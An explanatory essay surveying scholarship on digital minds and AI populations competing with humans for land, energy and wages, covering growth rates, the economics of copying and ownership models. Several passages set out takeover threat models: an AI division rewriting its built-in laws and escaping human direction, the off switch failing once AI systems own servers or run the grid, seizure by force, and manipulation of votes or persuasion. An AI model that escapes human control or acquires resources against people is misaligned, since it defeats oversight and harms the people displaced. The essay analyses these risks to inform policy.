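# Digital populations and control of resources: whether they could be trusted, and what might bind them

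## What a digital population is and why its control of resources is feared

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests of its own. Nobody has shown that one exists yet, but philosophers, economists and AI researchers have written about digital minds for more than thirty years, largely because such a mind would be software that anyone with a spare computer could copy. A digital population (all the digital minds in existence, counting each running copy) could therefore grow about as fast as factories make hardware. It might do most of the world's work, including running power stations and data centres. Biological people need some of the same land and energy to stay alive, and the worry is that they would lose access to these resources.

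### Emulations and AI systems

Writers on the subject discuss two kinds of digital mind. One kind, an emulation or em, is copied from a human brain. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described the procedure and called the result an "upload". Technicians would take a brain apart, identify each small unit, such as a synapse or a cell, record its state and connections, and run a model of the whole on a computer. If the model of each unit were good enough, the computer would respond to inputs as the original brain did. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. An em would have the memories, skills and motives of the person whose brain was copied.

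The other kind is an AI system with lasting goals, which engineers create by training rather than by scanning a brain. Unlike a program that answers a question and stops, a system that pursues an aim over years has a use for next year's electricity and almost anything else that furthers its aim, and that aim need not resemble a human's.

It is not obvious how to count such minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, so each running copy should be counted. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They looked for a rule for telling one digital mind from another, but found none that satisfied them and left the question open.

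Caviola and Saad also use a narrower definition of a digital mind: a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. An AI system can compete for resources without that capacity. It can outbid a farmer for a field if it has money and a reason to want the field. Subjective experience may, however, affect moral status. Bostrom and Shulman say that a being has moral status if it, or its interests, matter morally to some degree for its own sake. If digital minds have moral status, switching them off or forbidding them to copy themselves may wrong them, and a world in which they hold most of the wealth might still be a good one. If they lack it, people who lose their land to them lose it to systems that don't matter morally for their own sake.

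### What digital minds live on

The subsistence cost of a mind is the lowest income that can sustain it. That income pays for food, shelter and care for a human, and for hardware and power for a digital mind. The hardware is usually measured by its compute, the number of operations it performs per second (FLOP/s). Estimates of how much compute one human-like mind needs vary widely. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) estimated ten trillion operations per second (10^13) by scaling up from the circuitry of the retina. Hanson assumed 10^15 instructions per second. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey used 10^15 FLOP/s and calculated that a trillion digital minds would need 10^27 FLOP/s.

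Hanson also estimated the physical needs of ems running on nanomechanical computers, which some engineers had proposed but nobody has yet built. An em's brain could fit into a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall, run about 260 times faster than a human brain, and draw about 16 watts. He thought that billions of these ems could live and work in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. A billion of them would draw 16 gigawatts, roughly what sixteen large nuclear reactors produce. Such a population would need little floor space, but a great deal of energy and land on which to generate it.

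### The fear and where it came from

The fear is that a digital population which runs the power stations and data centres may prefer more computers to farms, homes and people. It could do so without hating anyone, if a hectare of solar panels were worth more to it than a hectare of wheat.

Moravec gave an early version in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992). He imagined minds that live by trading the products of their labour for memory space and computing cycles. Those that earn too little to cover their needs shrink and disappear, or merge with others. He expected human minds moved into this world to do badly, because each would have to maintain a simulated body and translate every transaction into something it could see or touch. A few might survive by making human-flavoured art. Others would replace their parts one by one with better software until, in his view, nothing human was left.

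Moravec was much more cheerful about people who stay biological in his essay of the following year. He pictured them living on taxes from robot industries, with governments lowering the retirement age step by step towards birth. Hanson's 1994 essay falls somewhere between the two. He predicted that copying would drive down wages for both humans and ems while total wealth rose. People who owned a broad spread of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to ems, could stop working and still grow richer. People whose wealth lay in their ability to work would lose out unless someone compensated them. He thought even the winners who declined to be copied should expect to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

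The bleakest version reached a wide public through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage from Moravec's later book *Robot*, which describes how northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials after North and South America joined. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people who could not afford necessities would die out. The harm would be incidental because the robots would be competing with each other, and people would merely be in the same market. Moravec acknowledged that the marsupial analogy is limited because real markets are not completely free. Governments collect taxes, and he thought taxation might keep people in high style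 on the fruits of robot labour, perhaps for a long while. Joy nonetheless took Moravec's view to be that humans clearly face extinction.

In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described futures in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent systems but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. He argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. In later work, he and Carl Shulman write that unregulated evolutionary dynamics would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run.

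### Three degrees of control

These writers often seem to disagree because they are describing different arrangements of power. It helps to distinguish three degrees of control a digital population might have: working, owning and governing.

When digital minds only work, they run on hardware that humans own. Moravec wanted this arrangement for Earth. In his plan, stockholders keep collecting dividends after the last human employee has left, and voters set the taxes, but robots have no vote. Engineers write company law, with human rights and anti-trust provisions, into the software that governs each firm's choices. He had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because a designer could build a robot to enjoy the role.

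One degree of control is ownership, in which digital minds hold property, sign contracts and borrow under human law. Hanson's ems live this way. An em borrows to buy the hardware for a copy, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. As Moravec pointed out, the law already has a model for owners that are not human beings. A corporation can own property and make contracts, but it has no right to life, and competitors or courts may put an end to it.

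When digital minds govern, they run production and enforce the law themselves. Moravec imagined this happening in space. In his scenario, a company fails and leaves behind a research division among the asteroids, with no owner, tax collector or customers on Earth. The division's built-in laws rarely apply there, and they gradually stop constraining it as it rewrites itself without direction from human voters. In a press piece preserved by Elon University, he called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and expected it to turn all the local materials into machines and use all the available solar energy to run them.

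A safeguard that works at one degree of control may fail at the next, and the off switch is the simplest example. While people own the hardware, they can legally cut the power. Once a digital mind owns its servers and has paid its electricity bill, cutting the power is a breach of contract or a seizure of property, and a court might order the supply restored. When digital minds operate the grid, people no longer control the power supply.

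Taxation fails later but in a similar way. A tax on digital owners can support every human alive for as long as somebody collects it, and collection depends on who the inspectors and police are. Moravec's own plan is weak here. He proposed punishing disobedient robot companies, where necessary, with force bought from other robot companies, and giving all of them built-in "police" clauses that would lead them to suppress outlaws together. People would still vote and own the shares, but robot companies would already do the enforcing. An economy could thus reach the degree of governing in one respect while humans still held every title deed.

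The shift from one degree of control to another could also be abrupt. Bostrom and Shulman observe that massacring a human population destroys a country's production, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population but leaves the hardware intact acquires the production. They also worry that if wars, revolutions and expropriations (seizures of property without consent or fair payment) keep coming at their usual intervals, but measured in digital time, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them. If ems run 260 times as fast as humans, which is Hanson's figure, arrangements that protect a person's property for eighty years would have to hold for about 20,800 years as the ems experience time, several times the length of recorded history.

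### Wanting, taking and stopping

Digital minds raise three separate questions: whether they would want the resources that people use, whether they could take those resources, and what would stop them from doing so. People can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to all three.

Hanson asked what would happen if ems refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital by force. He compared this to short people rising up tonight and killing all the tall people. Most societies contain groups that could take over if they coordinated, but they seldom try. Short people have tall friends, and they know that blond people might be killed next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so Hanson concluded that letting ems live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people would help keep the peace. He thought it especially unwise to treat ems as property or tax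 them very heavily, and in a footnote he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

Hanson's comparison of ems to short people gives some reason not to fear an uprising. The comparison is weaker because ems, unlike short people, would be copies of a few dozen individuals and could multiply as fast as factories could build bodies for them. Copies of one mind might find it much easier to coordinate, although Hanson expected some families of copies to be loyal and others to fight constantly. The argument also addresses only a takeover by force, and digital minds that never broke a law could still buy the land. The integration Hanson recommends, with full access to loans and markets, would make them less likely to want a revolt, but it would also enable them to outbid everyone else.

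Moravec's advice is almost the opposite of Hanson's. He would keep the machines as property and build them to like it. They disagree partly because they had different kinds of mind in view. An em inherits human motives, and humans have resented bondage wherever they have been put in it. A designed AI system might not resent it, provided that its designers succeed in giving it the motives they intended. Bostrom and Shulman accept that designing an AI's motives is not generally wrong, but they doubt that consent settles the moral question when someone has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

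Digital minds could take resources by force, but they could also use other methods. They could bid for resources, or vote for them if they had the vote. Bostrom and Shulman think that one-person-one-vote democracy could not survive unchanged once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause. Digital minds could also persuade people that the resources are rightly theirs, for instance because each of them gets far more well-being out of a kilowatt-hour than a human does. A safeguard against one of these methods may do nothing about the others. For example, a strong police force would protect a landlord's lawful sale of a tenant's farm to digital minds.

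### The position in late 2026

The AI agents of late 2026 do work, but no major legal system lets them hold property in their own name. Companies own or rent the processors they run on, and whatever an agent earns belongs to the person or firm that runs it. An agent may operate a company's bank account, but the company owns the account, and people own the company.

The number of agents is hard to state, partly because it is unclear what counts as one agent. Caviola and Saad cite a figure of more than 400 million weekly users for ChatGPT in February 2025. One could describe that as a single model or as a vast number of short-lived copies, few of which had an aim that outlasted the conversation. A company that has trained a model can run as many instances as its hardware allows, so it can quickly put one system to work in very many places, as the ChatGPT figure shows.

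*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reviewed the literature and found that most academic experts did not regard the AI systems of 2025 as conscious. Forecasts for later years are much less settled. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed participants only about digital minds whose capacity for well-being at least roughly matches a typical human's. The median participant gave a 20% chance that such a mind would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind to be capable of experience in principle, but expected a machine-learning system to come first. They also expected companies to lead production in the first decade, mostly in a few powerful countries such as the United States and China.

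Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important, and the differences between groups partly support this. The median estimate for 2040 was 50.5% among specialists in digital minds, 50% among AI researchers and policy experts, 35% among philosophers and scientists, and 15% among professional forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters. A larger survey, which Caviola and Saad cite as less prone to this bias, found that AI researchers and the American public both gave even odds of AI systems with subjective experience existing by 2050.

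An AI system could compete with people for land or power without having any subjective experience, so none of these dates is a forecast of when that competition might begin. Most participants thought it unlikely that digital minds would arrive before AI systems able to match humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. If they are right, machines capable of running power stations will exist before there is evidence about whether those machines have interests of their own. In 2025 Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for the emergence of digital minds.

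## How fast a digital population could grow

A digital population grows by acquiring hardware. An owner, or a digital mind with its own money, buys a processor and the power to run it, then installs a copy of a mind that already knows its job. The copy's earnings pay for another processor, which runs another copy. A newborn human takes about twenty years to become a skilled worker, but a copied mind is skilled from the start, so the only delay before the next copy is the time needed to earn the price of another machine and build it.

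A population of one million copies that doubles every month would reach about a billion after ten months and 8.2 billion, roughly the number of living humans, after thirteen. It would pass a trillion after twenty. If it doubled once a year instead, it would take thirteen years to match the human population, which would leave time for several elections and many new laws. Much of the disagreement about digital populations is therefore about the doubling time.

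### What a copy costs and what it earns

Carl Shulman worked through this loop at present-day prices in a podcast by Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. An H100, an AI chip designed by Nvidia, costs about $30,000 and, he estimates, performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. An AI system as productive as a professional on $100 an hour would earn the price of the chip in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous work. Electricity for the chip, which draws 700 watts, would add only 14 cents an hour at the average price of about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour given in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026).

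The payback time is the price of the hardware divided by what the copy earns per hour after running costs. To pay back $30,000 in a month, a copy has to earn about $41 an hour after those costs. At $1 an hour, payback takes nearly three and a half years. Competition among billions of copies would push the wage below $100, but chips would probably get cheaper too, and the doubling time depends on whether wages or chip prices fall faster.

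An H100 can do as much arithmetic as a brain but doesn't have enough memory to store a brain-sized model. Shulman proposes spreading one large model over about 1,000 chips and running it thousands of times as often as a brain would run. "One chip per mind" is therefore an average over a large cluster.

### Running speed

Such a cluster could run a thousand minds at human speed or one mind at a thousand times human speed. Each second of a mind's experience takes a certain number of operations, so running a mind twice as fast takes twice as many operations per second. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that an em's hardware cost stays roughly proportional to its speed from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed.

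A slow emulation needs as much memory as a fast one, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains. Halving an emulation's speed therefore roughly halves its cost at first, but saves almost nothing once memory is the main expense. On this basis, Hanson estimated that the slowest speed worth using is between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed.

A count of minds can therefore mislead. A thousand ems running at 1,000 times human speed use as much compute as a million at human speed, and they can do about as much thinking. The faster ems would also experience population growth as much slower than biological humans would. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar month feels like 83 years, so an em in a population that doubles monthly would see it double about once in what feels like a human lifetime.

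Hanson calls it a myth that fast minds must produce a fast-growing economy. Using the same hardware to run fewer, faster minds adds little to total output, though it helps managers and programmers, who have many tasks to coordinate.

### Hanson's em economy

Hanson's scenario assumes that engineers can emulate brains cheaply, copy the emulations ("ems") and run them at different speeds, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. It also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so employers want em labour for a long time.

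Under those assumptions, he expects the economy to double every few weeks, because factories in an em economy could make workers as quickly as they make everything else. Today's factories can make more machines but not more workers to operate them. He bases his estimate on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on the historical shifts from foraging to farming to industry, in which each era grew faster than the one before. If that pattern continues, the economy in the next era would double in less than a month, and the era would last a year or two.

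Neither ground is strong. The series has only three points, and a factory that has produced its own weight in goods has not necessarily reproduced its own machine tools. If he were right, however, 12 to 24 monthly doublings would multiply the economy by about 4,000 to 17 million.

Robin Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that a typical em (brain emulation) would run at 1,000 times human speed, and that he did not know what would follow the em era. *Variations*, a chapter of his book, says the first ems would run at about human speed, but most would soon move to a common speed somewhere between 250 and 4,000 times that. Because computing would keep getting cheaper, the em population, weighted by speed, would grow even faster than the economy.

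Some of this growth doesn't depend on innovation. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers a case in which half of it comes from making more ems. The economy then doubles twice for every step of innovation, so ten steps yield twenty doublings.

His assumption about other kinds of AI looks the most doubtful. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a machine-learning system a 50% chance of being the first digital mind and a brain simulation only 15%, though the copying loop would work for either.

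### Shulman's economy of AIs and robots

Shulman's version relies on AI systems as good as the best human workers rather than on scanned brains, and it assumes those systems can control robots well enough to do manual work. Human labor then no longer limits any part of production, so growth depends on how quickly the whole industrial system can copy itself. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. In the 2024 interview, Shulman thought it more likely than not that such a transition would clearly begin within twenty years.

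Shulman used living things to show that short doubling times are physically possible. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, and that an economy that makes computer chips is very complicated. Shulman replied that large animals spend much of their time finding food, whereas farm chickens with unlimited feed grow larger than wild adults in six weeks. He added that every human brain has to learn from scratch, while engineers can copy a trained AI system whole. His reply weakens the objection, but it doesn't show how soon engineers could build an industrial system that reproduces as quickly as duckweed.

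Shulman uses payback times to estimate how fast growth could be. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and with good enough software one could replace several factory workers and pay for itself in well under a year. Thin-film solar panels in a sunny desert return the energy used to make them in about eight months. Rapid expansion worsens the energy payback, because new panel factories take energy to build and have less time to return it. Shulman still expects the energy supply to reach the point of doubling about every month, because he expects solar technology to improve roughly another tenfold. Early commercial panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s, and panels now cost about $1 per watt. His monthly figure depends on the further tenfold improvement, which is an extrapolation.

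Wiblin also asked why decades of better computers have not already sped up growth. Shulman said that doubling the amount of compute has historically brought only about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, because computers could do only a small part of the economy's work. He expects each doubling of compute to bring a full doubling of revenue or more as AI systems take over the rest of that work. If the figure stays near a fifth while AI systems spread through the economy, that would be evidence against his forecast.

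### Two attempts to forecast the numbers

Caviola and Saad asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. They asked how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity (the capacity to be benefited or harmed) of various numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion.

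If we treat these medians as a single path, the doubling time is about five weeks in the second year, just under four months over the next three years, and six months over the last five. The typical participant expected something near Hanson's pace at first, followed by a slowdown. But participants disagreed enormously. Excluding answers of "never", the average was 89 years for a billion humans and almost 500 for a trillion. One participant imagined two outcomes after people created a million digital minds without much thought. If people noticed what they had done and stopped, reaching a billion would take centuries, but if the minds had a drive to procreate, it would take only a couple more years. The question also favours answers that predict fast growth, because a digital mind that somebody can build by 2040 is presumably not very hard to build.

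Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, instead counts digital minds, which he defines as systems that show enough of five observable traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a physical or virtual environment, the ability to learn, and flexible intelligence. They need not have subjective experience. He estimates their number in two ways.

The first method starts from uses for digital minds, such as virtual friends, tutors, office workers, game characters and robots. For each use, he estimates when a workable product will appear and how many customers will adopt it. The medians add up to about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The high estimate for 2050 is 91 billion, but it assumes that every use reaches the top of its range.

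The other way starts from chips, and Shiller projects the world's AI compute under five scenarios, which range from 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s in 2050. He then assumes that between 0.001% and 10% of it goes to digital minds and divides by the compute that one mind needs. The result depends heavily on the compute per mind. In his moderate scenario, with a 0.01% share, there would be about 2.3 billion digital minds in 2050 if each needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is roughly what it takes to run Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, at 100 tokens (fragments of words) per second. If each mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a common estimate for the human brain, the same chips would support only 3.3 million.

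### The energy needs of a trillion minds

A trillion minds running at 10^15 FLOP/s each would need 10^27 FLOP/s in total. Nvidia's B200 chip has a peak rate of 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format and draws 1,000 watts, so each mind would use 222 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain. The table compares these two power figures with Shulman's round figures for humanity's energy use, 10^13 watts, and for the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, 2 × 10^17 watts.

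| | At the B200's efficiency | At 20 watts a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Power for a trillion minds | 2.2 × 10^14 watts | 2 × 10^13 watts |
| Multiple of humanity's energy use | 22 | 2 |
| Share of sunlight reaching Earth | 0.11% | 0.01% |

The B200 column is optimistic for today's hardware, because it leaves out cooling and assumes chips run at their peak rate, which real programs rarely reach. But Shiller reports that chips are becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If that continued, the gap to 20 watts would close in about seven years.

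Generating power equal to a thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth would take a lot of land. If desert panels deliver 50 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, a trillion human-speed minds running on B200s would need 4.4 million square kilometres of panels, nearly half the Sahara. At 20 watts a mind, they would need 400,000 square kilometres, somewhat more than the area of Germany. At Hanson's typical speed, the same trillion minds would need 1,000 times as much power. That is more than all the sunlight reaching Earth if they ran at the B200's efficiency, and a tenth of it if a human-speed mind used 20 watts.

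Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. Shulman therefore treats waste heat as the final limit on growth on this planet. He supposes that civilisation could run on 5% or 10% of incoming sunlight, or about a million watts per person. That would support 50,000 brain equivalents per person, or 400 trillion in all. If nuclear reactors supplied power equal to 5% of incoming sunlight, their heat would warm the planet by roughly 5°C, according to a simple radiation calculation that ignores feedbacks such as melting ice. Solar panels would add less heat, because some of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. By the same calculation, a trillion minds on B200s would warm the planet by only about 0.1°C. A population that started at a million and doubled monthly would reach Shulman's 400 trillion in about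 29 months.

### Which limit would bind first

A digital population that doubled every month would run out of new chips almost at once. On Shiller's figures, the AI chips made in 2025 added about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, enough for 13 million brain-scale minds, or about a million a month. Doubling a population of one million in a month would therefore use all the AI chips the world made that month, and the next doubling would need twice as many. Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has been doubling about every ten months, but if output had doubled since 2025, the shortage would come only a month later. Reaching 8.2 billion minds would take about 630 years of production at the 2025 rate.

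Shulman answers that buyers could afford to expand the factories quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If customers had to pay for all that plant in a single year, chip prices would more than double, but a mind that earns back the price of its chip in 300 hours could afford that. Even if the expansion is profitable, someone has to build the machines, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, supplies the lithography machines that print the most powerful chips. Until robots can build such machines, the early doublings would probably take many months each.

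Capital matters more as the population grows. At $30,000 per mind, a trillion minds would cost $30 quadrillion, which is 6,000 times the yearly spending on AI chips in Shiller's most optimistic scenario. The loop could not get that far without much cheaper hardware or an economy many times its current size.

Opinions differ on whether electricity would limit growth. Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's electricity would support about 10^23 FLOP/s at present efficiency, enough for 100 million brain-scale minds, and he does not expect power to be a major constraint below that level. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants were more concerned, and their responses include a warning that AI will run into energy limits around 2030. A population of a million minds that doubled monthly would run short of chips well before it passed 100 million in the seventh month.

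Shiller disagrees that chips are the main obstacle. He thinks there will be enough compute for most of the digital minds people want, so their numbers will depend more on demand. A person has only so many hours for virtual friends, and companies may prefer tools without personalities. His conclusion is reasonable for small minds that companies build as products, but less convincing for minds that work, because they or their owners could create more demand by spending the earnings on more copies. Shiller also says that research could absorb almost unlimited compute, and that AI systems free to pursue their own goals might reproduce in very large numbers, which his consumer model leaves out.

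Governments could slow growth by refusing permits for factories and power stations, or more directly by capping the number of copies. Shulman doubts that national rules would hold for long, because a state such as the United Arab Emirates could invite the industry in and multiply its income a hundredfold, and rival powers would fear falling behind militarily. But he thinks an agreement among the great powers could slow growth considerably, perhaps to one doubling a year. At that rate, the population would take about 29 years to grow from one million minds to 400 trillion.

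## How people could be outbid for land and energy

A digital population needs land for data centres and power stations, and it could buy that land. If a solar company offers a farmer more than a field would ever earn from wheat, the farmer will probably sell. Once most fields have been sold this way, people have less land to live on and must compete for it at the higher price. They can bid with their wages or their property, and wages look much less dependable.

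### What copying does to wages

Hanson illustrated the effect of copying on wages with an emulation who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't much mind whether she has copies, so she agrees if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living after repaying any loan for its hardware. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers their fees, so copying continues until fees fall to the minimum she would accept for a copy. Even if most emulations refused these terms, copies of one willing lawyer could fill the whole market. Many of the existing contract lawyers would lose their work, even though the total number of contract lawyers would grow.

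In io9's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said the wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training one em divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the work. With a billion copies, the training cost per copy is close to nothing. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years costs about 68 cents an hour, and its electricity adds 14 cents, so the subsistence cost of a digital mind on today's hardware would be roughly 83 cents an hour before interest. A person who worked 2,000 hours a year at that wage would earn about $1,650, which doesn't cover food and rent in any rich country.

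Wages would fall to the minimum of 83 cents only when factories can make hardware as fast as buyers want it. While chips are scarce, their rental price stays high and so do wages, which is why early copies could pay for themselves so quickly.

The research group Epoch AI gives a more general derivation in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Output (Y) depends on labour (L), capital such as machines and buildings (K), land (W) and the level of technology (A):

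Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is aY/L. If digital minds can do any job that people do, L includes them. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and digital minds multiply L by 1,000. If capital stays the same, wages fall by 94%, because each worker has a thousandth of the tools. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages still fall by half, because there is no more land than before. Technology would then have to double output to return wages to their original level.

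Without the land term, wages would not fall in the second case. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) reaches the same result. If the economy can produce more of every input, human wages may stay where they were while their share of income shrinks towards zero. Wages fall along with that share when production also depends on land or other things that nobody can manufacture.

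Epoch AI expects better technology to hold wages up for years, perhaps long after AI systems can do every job, but not for ever, because even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, wages fall towards the cost of the energy an AI system needs, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. An AI system that never tires would produce more per unit of energy than a person, even on hardware no more efficient than a brain. Epoch AI guesses that the chance of wages falling below human subsistence is roughly one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

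Better technology does not increase the amount of land a wage can rent. In the formula above, the rent on a hectare is cY/W, so the ratio of the wage to the rent depends only on the number of workers per hectare. With 1,000 times as many workers, an hour's pay rents a thousandth of the land it used to. In the second case above, the wage halves while rent rises about 500-fold. These results assume that land always receives a tenth of income. That share could fall if inventions saved a great deal of land, or rise if land proved hard to replace.

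Until automation is complete, wages depend on how fast it proceeds. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always work left for people, and wages may rise for ever. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse.

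Even plentiful capital might not help people. The owner of a lathe will rent it to whoever gets the most out of it, and *Wages under superintelligence* argues that this would always be the AI system. People would then be left with what they could earn without tools or machines.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose a digital mind can check 1,000 invoices or answer 10 customer calls in an hour, while a person can check 5 invoices or answer 2 calls. The digital mind gives up 100 invoices for each call it answers, while the person gives up only 2.5. Total output is therefore higher if people take the calls.

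But a company can always have a digital mind answer the calls. At 83 cents an hour and ten calls an hour, that costs about 8 cents a call. The company has no reason to pay a person more than that per call, so someone who answers two calls an hour earns at most 17 cents an hour. She can't live on that, even though she is doing the job in which she has a comparative advantage.

The textbook case looks better for the human worker because it fixes the number of workers on each side. If there were only a million digital minds, all busy with invoices, moving one of them to the telephones would leave 1,000 invoices an hour unchecked, so a person could charge a good price for taking the calls. Copying removes that protection, because the company can leave its existing minds on the invoices and run one more for the price of the hardware.

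Epoch AI accepts that people could always find some work after full automation, but argues that this doesn't guarantee any particular wage. Customers who insist on a human being could keep pay higher, and so could laws that protect human workers from competition.

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, uses horses as a precedent. Horses and people lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors arrived. A horse could still pull a plough, but the ploughing no longer paid for its hay, and farmers stopped breeding horses to do it. Unlike horses, many people own land, which is an important limit to the comparison.

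### Korinek's two populations

Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, built a model of people and "artificially intelligent agents" in which the outcome depends on ownership. The Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* defines these agents as computer systems that behave autonomously, sense their environment, act on it and pursue goals. Standard economics treats people as consumers and machines as things they invest in. Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) instead treats both as populations that supply labour and "absorb" resources to maintain themselves, improve or multiply. He told the Darden School of Business that people consume food and machines absorb electricity, but the economic function is the same. Either population shrinks if its members absorb less than they need to subsist, and grows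 if they absorb more.

In the simplest version, output depends on a fixed amount of land (T) and on the combined work of L_h people and L_m machines, with productivities A_h and A_m:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

The absorption frontier is the set of all combinations of people and machines that this output can sustain indefinitely. It is tempting to assume that every machine on the frontier displaces a person, but Korinek shows that this is true only of unproductive machines. If s_h and s_m are the two subsistence costs, machines raise the number of people the land can support when

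(1−α) × A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

To produce a surplus, a machine must do more than 1/(1−α) times as much work per unit of upkeep as a person. This is because an extra machine must cover its upkeep from what it adds to output, whereas people also live on the rent from the land. Machines below this threshold compete with people for resources. The surplus from machines above it can feed more people, provided that people receive it.

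Some made-up numbers show how much depends on who does receive it. Let α be one half, so that half of all output goes to landowners. Suppose the land supports a million people when there are no machines, and a machine costs as much to maintain as a person but does four times the work. The model then gives these steady populations:

| Ownership of the land | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| No machines exist | 1,000,000 | 0 |
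| People own all of it | 1,333,000 | 667,000 |
| People and machines own half each | 926,000 | 2,181,000 |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 4,000,000 |

When people own all the land, machines raise the number of people by a third. Each person's work then earns only a quarter of the subsistence cost, and rent supplies the rest. The machines earn exactly their upkeep. The populations are the same whether people own the machines or the machines are, in Korinek's words, "emancipated but broke". If machines come to own half the land, there are fewer people than there would be without machines.

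In the last row, machines produce only for other machines. Korinek uses this case to argue that an economy does not need human customers. Businesses need somebody to buy their output, but the buyer can be a machine with money to spend.

The model is Malthusian, meaning it assumes that people multiply until their income only just keeps them alive. People in rich countries don't behave like that. Korinek and Stiglitz think the population could decline without starvation if more and more couples decided they could not afford the space and education for two children.

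Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) divides the ways machines could gain control of resources into those that respect property rights and those that don't. Within the market, machines might start out with some property, or accumulate it because they are more productive than people or more willing to put off spending. Outside the market, they might use superior intelligence to extract payments from people, or use force. His example of a non-market method is the computer virus, which runs on other people's processors without paying.

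Korinek also concludes that if machine productivity keeps rising, human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that people keep all the scarce resources and machines have no property rights. The second is that machines have no use for any of the scarce things that go into people's food and housing, which is hard to believe of land and energy. The third is that machines depend on human labour for something essential, as they do today, when people build and repair the chip factories. That dependence would end once robots could do the same work.

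Korinek thinks the competition may already have begun, but his evidence is thin. His 2019 slides divide American spending in 2018 into human absorption (consumption, 68% of GDP), machine absorption (investment, 18%) and shared absorption by government (17%). The investment figure includes new houses, which people live in, so it counts some human absorption as machine absorption. Korinek points out that it also leaves out some machine absorption, because firms record much of their spending on computer systems as a running cost.

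### Taxing what nobody can make

Korinek and Stiglitz ask whether taxes could keep people at the favourable end of the frontier. They show that a new machine worker, besides adding its own output, lowers existing workers' pay and raises the income of capital and land owners by the same amount. The owners have done nothing to earn that gain, so a government could tax it and compensate the workers. In the long run the gains go to the owners of things that nobody can make more of, such as land. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, so the tax needn't slow growth, and everyone could end up better off than before.

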